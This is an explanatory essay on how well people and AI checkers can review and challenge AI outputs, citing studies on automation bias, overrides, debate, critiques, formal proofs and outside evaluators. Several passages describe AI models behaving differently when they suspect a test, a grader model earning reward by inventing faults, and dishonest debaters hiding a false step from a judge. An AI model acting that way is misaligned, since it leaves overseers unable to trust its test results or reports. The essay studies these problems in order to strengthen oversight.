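Before programmers add a proposed change, called a pull request, to shared software, a colleague usually reviews it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

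People may not behave as they say they do in surveys. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a suggested revision, varying the code's complexity and whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The survey answers and these results could both be accurate, since accepting a short revision with one click is a smaller decision than approving a whole pull request. Still, managers should not rely on reviewers' own accounts of how careful they are.

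Some AI-written code gets no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These figures don't measure how many errors the reviews caught.

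### Does the reviewer improve on the machine?

A reviewer who corrects some errors may introduce others. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, and showed some of them a computer's risk score. The people who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge its accuracy or their own. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

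*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

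Later work mostly fits this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials, from 2024 to 2026, in which physicians worked with a language model. The model improved the physicians' scores in the two later trials, but physicians using it did not clearly beat the model alone in any of the three. Chanda and colleagues found similar results. CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which they reported its accuracy. Physicians using CORA reached 82.6%, but that figure covers all 320 questions in the study, so the comparison is only approximate.

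### Overriding a correct output

Some of this loss comes from people overruling correct outputs. The 2011 guidance told banks to track how overrides turned out, and two groups of economists have done something similar for employers and courts.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced a test that graded applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers could still overrule the test by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, but managers who did this more often hired workers who left sooner.

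It is hard to tell whether an override was a mistake, because a company sees only how the people it hires turn out. A manager who prefers a yellow applicant to a green one may have noticed something in the interview. The economists reasoned that if managers were using good private information, more overrides should lead to better hires, but they found that more overrides went with worse hires. Green applicants who were passed over but hired later also stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. Employers care about more than length of stay, so some of the overrides may have been right for other reasons.

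Angelova, Dobbie and Yang dealt with a similar problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which studies US bail judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. The court finds out whether a defendant would misbehave, for example by missing a hearing, only if the judge releases them.

The economists could get round this because the courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with the same risk score, and 12% of those released misbehave. A milder judge releases 80%, and 14% misbehave. A third releases 95%, and 15.5% misbehave. Extending a line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for the whole group, including the people the strict judge detained.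 Using an estimate like this for each risk score, the economists could calculate how many defendants would have misbehaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same overall release rate as a given judge. If the judge's own choices led to more misconduct than that, the overrides had made things worse.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did about as well as if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court would therefore do better to identify those judges than to apply one policy to everyone. Banning overrides would lose their corrections, and encouraging all judges to override more would mostly add mistakes.

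### Which condition was missing?

Lack of authority explains little of this, because the physicians could ignore the AI and the judges and hiring managers could overrule it. The experiments therefore show how well people review when they can already influence the individual output. Reviewers whose employer ignores their objections would presumably achieve less. The Joint Research Centre interviewed 13 of its participants and found hints of this problem. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, were not willing to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

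The evidence that lack of knowledge matters is much better. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings more often, and the developers accepted more bad revisions when the code was complex. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small breast-imaging simulation, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among residents with more training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that the judges who beat the algorithm made more use of relevant information it did not have and were less likely to overreact to striking events. Knowing the subject therefore seems to help most when the reviewer can also learn something about the case that the system missed.

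The role of incentives is harder to establish, because experimental participants do not have a manager waiting for the next file. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. A doctor who signed twenty notes a day without reading them would save an hour and a half, and would probably never hear about most of the errors. None of the experiments described here varied the time or reward for disagreeing with the AI while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how much of the failure comes from haste, and most may well underestimate its effect.

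### Which remedies work?

Training is the most common proposal for helping reviewers catch wrong AI outputs, but a 20-hour course in Pakistan did not stop physicians from following wrong advice. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Sterz and colleagues describe inconsistent benefits from training reviewers and from showing them how confident the system is.

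Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch wrong AI outputs. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and loan officers could see how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, but the discriminatory system still influenced them.

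An explanation may also increase trust without improving judgement. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject them. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with comments and detailed explanations beside the relevant lines. Participants trusted the version with detailed explanations most, but they agreed with the AI most often (89% of the time) when it gave comments without those explanations. The extra detail may have prompted them to question the recommendation, but lower agreement does not by itself show better judgement, because reviewers may be rejecting good advice.

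Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Their participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received ordinary explanations, but gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. But the dermatology physicians always answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less in practice than the laboratory results suggest.

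Accountability can also help, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Sterz and colleagues worried that requiring a report after every override would discourage reviewers from objecting. Accountability for accuracy is different because it also covers the errors reviewers let through.

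The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, a measure the experiment did not test. This would resemble the old override rule for banks, with the results going back to the person who made the override.

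### What happens when errors are rare?

Many of these experiments used systems that were wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate today. The physicians saw advice from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and the recruiters and loan officers saw recommendations from a much simpler statistical model. The share of wrong outputs also varied greatly between studies.

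| Task | Wrong outputs | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis in Pakistan | 3 of 6, planted | Scores over all six cases fell by 14 points |
| Mammograms | 12 of the last 40, planted | Radiologists rated 20% to 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and about 80% when it was right |
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18, planted | Physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts |
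| Dermatology questions | About 1 in 8, the system's own | Physicians who had been right kept their answer 65% of the time |
| Lung pathology | 120 of 5,264, the system's own | Pathologists adopted a harmful error 12 times |

The last row comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a randomised trial of a more accurate system. The system was wrong in 2.3% of observations. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output in 32 observations, or 0.6%, and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This is encouraging for patients, but the pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have been wrong about some of those cases without the AI too.

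Catch rates may fall as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row may well search less carefully. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, since an accurate system is likely to fail mainly on difficult cases, which is where developers accepted more bad code.

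A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean a worse result, however. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer corrects 130 of them, leaving 70. A better system makes only 20 errors, of which the reviewer corrects five, leaving 15. The catch rate has fallen from 65% to 25%, but far fewer errors remain. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2% of the better system's 980 correct outputs, though, that adds about 20 new errors. The total is then about 35, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the outputs.

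## Can a person challenge a system that knows more than they do?

The most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong AI ratings, and the judges who beat the bail algorithm made better use of facts it did not have. These findings are discouraging if the system is better at the work than anyone available to review it. Under the 2011 guidance, validators needed technical skill and knowledge of the business. Banks could expect to find such people because the models were built by people whose work others could follow, but for some AI systems there may be no one qualified to do the job.

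### Doing, checking and knowing the weak spots

Competence covers at least three abilities that people often treat as one: doing the task, checking someone else's answer, and saying where a system tends to fail.

Credit validators rarely need to score applicants themselves, and none could score 10,000 of them as consistently as a formula does. The validators in the lending example did not have to judge any applicant better than the system could to learn that it underrated self-employed people. Likewise, a critic of Long-Term Capital Management did not need to know how to run the fund's trades to see that the correlation it assumed had been much lower in 1992.

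Checking work can also be far easier than doing it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, so a patient clerk could do it by hand and reject a false list without knowing how to find a true one.

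To challenge a system effectively, a person must be able to check its answers or know where it fails, and preferably both. They need to be able to do the task themselves only if the answer can't be checked without working it out again, which is the case for much expert judgement.

### Diagnoses that most physicians would miss

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows why such a challenge is difficult. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system generates questions about the patient's history and orders tests, then uses the results to order more tests and revise its working diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared the system with physicians on simulated cases, including 304 very hard ones from the *New England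 Journal of Medicine*.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, while physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists or a team, so the gap is weak evidence of what a good hospital can do. But the person asked to sign off the system's answers would realistically be a generalist working alone.

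To improve on the system's results, that physician would have to override it mostly when it is wrong. At 83% accuracy, the system gets about 252 of the 304 cases right and 52 wrong. Replacing a right diagnosis with a different one always makes the result worse, while replacing a wrong one helps only if her own diagnosis is right. Suppose she finds the right diagnosis in 36% of the cases the system gets wrong, which is generous because those cases are probably harder than average. To break even over 100 overrides, she would need about 74 to fall on wrong answers, so that she corrected about 27 and spoiled 26. If she overrode at random, only about 17 would fall on wrong answers, and she would correct about six and spoil 83.

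A reviewer who is less accurate than the system helps only if she is quite good at telling which of its answers are wrong. Being right 36% or 60% of the time does not give her that ability.

The calculation changes if she can send a case to someone else instead of replacing the diagnosis with her own. Suppose she flags 45 cases as doubtful, 30 of which are wrong, and a team of specialists solves two thirds of the 45. The number of correct diagnoses among them rises from 15 to 30, and the overall score rises from 83% to 88%, even if she diagnosed none of them herself. She needed only a sense of where the system goes wrong and a team with time to take the cases.

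She could get that sense from the study's data. Researchers know the final diagnosis in each of the 304 cases, so they can sort the 52 misses by type of disease, missing tests or the system's apparent confidence. A physician who would have solved only a third of the cases could still learn from this that the system does badly with, say, drug reactions. The benchmark also recorded the system's requests for evidence, so a reviewer could check whether it had ordered a test that might have ruled out its diagnosis.

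Microsoft is planning a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Making this comparison in a hospital is an improvement over simulations. But comparing independent assessments shows only who is more accurate, not whether a physician who sees the system's answer can tell that it is wrong. A hospital that plans to rely on reviewers would need to know whether they can do this.

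### Proofs that a small program can check

Challenge is much easier in one case from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Few people could have found either proof, but a small program on an ordinary computer can check both.

The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The determinant has a well-known shortcut that avoids adding them all up, because the minus signs make so much cancel. The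 conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table with additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant *c*. This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial in *n*. For example, *n*^5 equals 2^(5 log *n*), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds 5 log *n*. The same is true for any larger exponent.

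Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages. It comes with about 73,000 lines in the formal language Lean, spread over 324 files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a brilliant mathematician, a language model or a program that tried steps at random. No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it, and the result did not depend on anyone doing so. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the certainty that Lean provides well above what journals normally require.

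The kernel supplies nearly all the competence that effective challenge requires for checking, and incentives and time pressure do not affect its verdict.

A person still has to check that the theorem Lean verified is the intended one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about mistakes in translating a theorem into it, which could lead Lean to verify a proof of something else. Suppose the formal definition of a computation accidentally forbade reusing an intermediate result. Lean would accept a correct proof about the restricted computations, and the headline would describe a stronger theorem than anyone had proved. To rule this out, a mathematician has to read the definitions and the final statement, which make up a small fraction of the 73,000 lines. Bank validators know this kind of work, because a bank may be using a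 sound model of one thing as a model of another.

Human experts can sometimes check a result themselves, even one that no person had managed to find. Aaronson's post also reports a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers had spent decades looking for a method this fast that doesn't rely on chance. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the main ideas were generated entirely by AI, and that they carefully verified the work before simplifying it.

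### Why most decisions have no such checker

Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a correct proof, and because everything needed to judge the proof is in the file. Hardly any decision about a person meets both conditions. Whether a borrower will repay is a clear enough question, but the bank won't know the answer for two years, and may never know if it rejects the application. Reasonable people define a fair rejection differently. A diagnosis depends on facts about the patient's body that may not be in any record.

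Even where exact statements are possible, writing them down can be laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a proof whose difficult part, an argument about probabilities, is not too hard for Claude to put into Lean, a proof assistant. The trouble comes from showing that a computer can carry out a certain string of simple operations quickly, a step so obvious that Fortnow did not mention it when he explained the proof in January 2025. Software makers also struggle, even though software is more exact than most human affairs. One way to verify a program is to take its code and a description of what it should do, and generate a list of statements to prove. According to a June talk published by Lean (2026), this has not scaled so far with proof assistants.

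A program can check parts of a decision even when it can't check the whole. No program can settle whether the nurse in the lending example deserved her loan, but a simple one could compare the income the clerk typed with the figure on her payslip and flag that one was twelve times the other. It seems odd to ask a loan officer with two minutes per file to do arithmetic that a computer does perfectly. An organisation that moves such checks to a program leaves the reviewer more time for what only a person can judge.

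### Asking authors to explain their work

A checker can confirm that a result is true without anyone learning why it is true. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls an example from long before AI wrote proofs. As a new graduate student, he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead of the details, and he had none to offer. Someone in that position can vouch for the result but would struggle to say which assumption matters most or where the method would stop working, which are questions a validator asks about a model.

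STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. Its programme committee wrote that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expects that such authors would mostly be unable to explain their result or answer questions about it. STOC therefore requires named authors, limits each to five submissions, and asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on camera and give the talk. A reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

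This separates proving a theorem from understanding it. Anyone who proved a hard theorem could once nearly always explain it, so conferences only had to ask for the proof. STOC now asks for evidence of understanding as well.

The video is a fairly weak test, though. Reviewers cannot use it to ask questions, and an author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, and many probably won't. The STOC list showed 1,665 submissions in November, and at 20 minutes each, the videos would take 555 hours to watch. A ten-minute conversation with an author would reveal more, but holding one for every submission would also take a lot of time. The committee describes the rules as experiments.

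### Can AI help people check AI?

If checking is too hard for a reviewer, another AI system might make it easier. Researchers have worked on three main methods, often grouped as scalable oversight: written critiques, debates between models, and breaking a task into parts small enough to check. Each is meant to replace a question the reviewer cannot answer with questions they can.

A model can critique an answer by listing its flaws, leaving a person to decide whether each flaw is real. An expert may need days to notice that page 40 of a proof assumes what the proof sets out to show, but may need only minutes to confirm it once someone has pointed to the page. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working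 with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, identifies one reason an AI critic may invent faults. DeepSeek trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and describe their faults. The training rewarded correct grades, so the model could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low grade while describing faults that were not there. DeepSeek then trained a further check on whether the reported faults were real. Using both the grader and this check, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously difficult mathematics competition for university students.

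Working researchers have used critiques as well. Before the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini model and meant partly to find technical mistakes. Google later reported that 97% of the authors who answered its survey found the feedback helpful. This is encouraging, but the survey measured satisfaction, and an author could be satisfied with feedback that missed an error in the paper.

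The main weakness of critiques is that a reviewer can check the flaws a critic lists but can't check that the list is complete. If the critic finds nothing, either the answer is sound or the critic has missed a flaw, perhaps because it has the same blind spots as the system it is checking. A reviewer who needs the critic's help probably can't tell which.

Debate partly fixes this by giving a second model a reason to look for what the first left out. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge, rewarding whichever wins. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A dishonest debater has to make every step of a long argument look sound, while an honest one only has to find one bad step and show it to the judge. The judge can then settle the dispute over that step, even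 without understanding the whole argument.

The evidence from human judges is moderately good. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who saw two AI systems argue opposite sides were 4% to 10% more accurate, depending on the topic, than those who consulted a single AI. Debate most helped people whose prior beliefs matched the scientific mainstream, but it also moved some sceptics towards the right answer. However, people can look up most such claims, which makes them much easier to check than a diagnosis that two thirds of physicians would miss.

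Debate also has a known weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 200 plausible claims, at least one of which must be false, and neither side can work out which. The honest debater can truthfully say that the argument fails somewhere but cannot show the judge where. To the judge, this looks like an objection without a reason. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computing effort as a dishonest one, provided that small errors about individual claims do not change the conclusion. That assumption seems reasonable for some arguments, but it plainly fails for others, such as a long chain of deductions in which the conclusion depends on every step.

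Decomposition, which needs no opponent, means dividing a task into steps that a person or a simple program can check, and checking every one. Small errors accumulate, so if each step is right 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps comes out entirely right only 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless completed more than a million steps without an error in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. They gave each move to a language model separately and repeated the question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

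The best results of 2026 are arguably the Lean proofs, since a formal proof divides a huge argument into steps so small that a program can check every one. The people involved knew exactly how the parts fitted together in both the puzzle and the proofs, because the researchers supplied the strategy for the puzzle, and the rules of logic guarantee that correct steps make a correct proof.

Ordinary work has no such guarantee. A reviewer could divide one of MAI-DxO's diagnoses into small questions, such as whether a blood result is really in the record, whether the disease usually causes this rash, and whether anyone has ordered the test that would rule it out. A nurse or a student could answer most of them. But even if all the answers were satisfactory, the diagnosis might still be wrong because the panel never considered another disease that fits the facts better. Similarly, every formula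 in a bank's spreadsheet can be right while the model rests on an assumption that nobody listed as a step.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far these methods could extend, using games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. It measured the gap in general ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player would score about ten times as many points as the weaker. At that gap, the estimated success rate for oversight was 51.7% in a debate game, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in computer code. The games were simple, and the exact figures probably won't carry over to hospitals or banks. But the difference between the two results suggests that there is no general answer to how much cleverer a system can be than its overseer, because it depends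 heavily on whether the task lets the overseer check a small part and learn something about the rest.

The most useful help for a physician reviewing MAI-DxO might be as modest as a critic that lists the three facts least consistent with the diagnosis. She could look them up and refer the case if even one held. She would then be acting on checks she can make, instead of on a feeling that the system is wrong. The Boston study as described won't show whether this would lift her overrides to anything like the 74 in 100 she needs.

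### A credit model does not notice its validator

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way when someone is examining it. Bank validators never had to worry about that, because a credit formula gives an applicant the same score whether a loan officer or a validator enters the figures. Test results therefore carry over to real use as long as the applicants are similar.

Recent language models often write, in their reasoning before they answer, that they may be in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

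Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence for an AI system than for a credit model, because the AI system might behave worse when it sees no sign of a test. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. The problem is worst for tests of whether the system follows instructions when nobody is watching. A system that cannot recognise a rare disease will miss it whether or not it suspects a test, so tests of accuracy should stay fairly reliable unless the system has some reason to do badly on purpose.

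Knowing where a system fails is the ability that a less expert reviewer can most realistically acquire. Much of that knowledge comes from tests, but a system may recognise a test and behave differently. Records of ordinary use are better evidence of its behaviour because the system is less likely to mistake routine work for a test, but validators can collect them only after people have started to rely on it. Banks already compare a model's outputs with later results because markets and customers change. Validators of a system that may recognise tests would need this comparison even if conditions stayed the same.

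## Who is independent enough to challenge an AI system or its developer?

A reviewer who cannot judge an AI system alone needs help from another AI system or from people who study how the first one fails. That help is of little use if the checker makes the same mistakes as the system or has a reason to keep quiet about them. Bank supervisors dealt mostly with the second problem, by looking at reviewers' pay, reporting lines and stake in the verdict. For AI checkers, shared mistakes matter at least as much as reasons to keep quiet.

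### Checkers with the same blind spots

An AI checker may share the errors of the model it checks, even though it has no bonus or promotion at stake. Developers train most language models on much the same internet text, using similar methods and sometimes one another's outputs. If many web pages repeat a wrong dose for a drug, one model may recommend that dose and another may approve it, even if rival companies built them. Validators of the Gaussian copula could have had the same problem if they had compared their bank's valuations with those of other banks using the formula, because the shared formula would have produced similar valuations.

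Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each of two checkers misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20% of the 200 errors that got past the first, so 40 errors (4%) get past both. If their misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each checker's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 120 errors, which is three times as many as an organisation would expect if it assumed independence.

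A less accurate second checker can therefore leave fewer errors overall if its misses are independent of the first checker's. For example, one that independently misses 40% of the errors would leave 80 instead of 120.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree based on their accuracy alone, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-choice questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, that is 8.7 of the 18.7 points between chance and perfect agreement, a similarity of 0.46. The published measure also uses the probability each model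 gives to every option.

Goel and co-authors found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. The judges included Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

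In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found something similar among more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would produce a match about a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Buying the checking model from a competitor therefore probably helps less than one would hope.

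Some of the favouritism may come from a model recognising its own style. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model could pick out its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

An organisation can also make a checker more independent by giving it different evidence. A second model that saw only the nurse's typed income would probably agree with the lending system's rejection. The same model with access to her payslip could catch the error, even if the two were trained similarly. This works for errors that come from missing or mistyped facts, but not for a mistaken belief that both models learned from the same web pages.

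### AI agents as bank validators

Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) used AI agents to both build and validate models in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*. One team of agents explored the data, built and tested a model, and documented it. A second team checked the documentation against the requirements, rebuilt the model to see whether it got the same results, examined whether the design made sense, and analysed the model's performance. Each team had an agent that judged the others' work, and a person could step in. The researchers tried the teams on data about card fraud, card approvals and the credit risk of a loan portfolio.

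These examples show that agents can carry out the steps of a validation. A bank would also want to know what share of planted faults they find, and how human validators do on the same models. Shared blind spots matter least in rebuilding a model, since the numbers either match or they don't. They matter much more in judging whether the design makes sense. If a single language model runs both teams and tends to overlook that data on card customers are a poor guide to small businesses, the first team will build a credit score with that fault and the second will pass it. Ashdown's human validators caught this fault because somebody on the staff knew the business.

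Someone also has to be accountable for the verdict. An agent cannot be fired for a careless approval, and it has no standing to take a dispute with the head of lending to the risk committee. A bank could name an employee to evaluate the agents' work, as the 2011 guidance asked banks to do for outside validators. But an employee who signs forty fluent reports a month is in much the same position as the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty draft replies. She would do better to rerun a few of the agents' tests than to read every report.

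The bank also has to decide who controls the agents. If the lending department can run the validation agents as often as it likes before submitting a model, it can keep rewriting the documentation until the agents stop flagging problems, even if the model is no better. The bank could prevent this by letting only the validators write the agents' instructions and by keeping a record of every run.

### Who can check a developer?

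An organisation that buys an AI system usually cannot see how the developer trained it or what went wrong in testing. It has to rely on the developer's account unless someone with access has checked that account.

| Checker | Who pays | Access | Right to publish | Power to delay a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house safety team | The developer, often partly in shares | Usually the widest | With the developer's permission | As much as managers grant |
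| Internal audit | The developer | Wide, if the auditors understand what they see | None; it reports to the board | Only through the board |
| METR, an outside evaluator, at Anthropic | Donors; the developer supplies free use of its models | Broad, but the developer can refuse requests | Yes, after the developer's redactions | None |
| US bank examiner, for comparison | A government agency | Guaranteed by law | Findings mostly stay confidential | Can require corrective action |

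In-house safety teams know the most and can raise problems earliest, while a model is still in training. But their pay and the value of their shares depend on the company's success. Some also build the safeguards they assess, which bank supervisors would have regarded as development work. Internal auditors could test whether managers dealt with the safety team's warnings, as bank auditors do with validators' warnings, if the developer employs auditors who can tell a serious warning from a minor one.

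Outside evaluators have less to lose from bad news than the developer does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would therefore read the secret material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Their independence is unusually important because the public has no other way to check the evidence.

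### METR at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a California nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. According to its home page, it has carried out pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best public example of what an outside evaluator can and cannot do.

The question was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build better models, their abilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come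 from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report, and found that the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to revise the public text.

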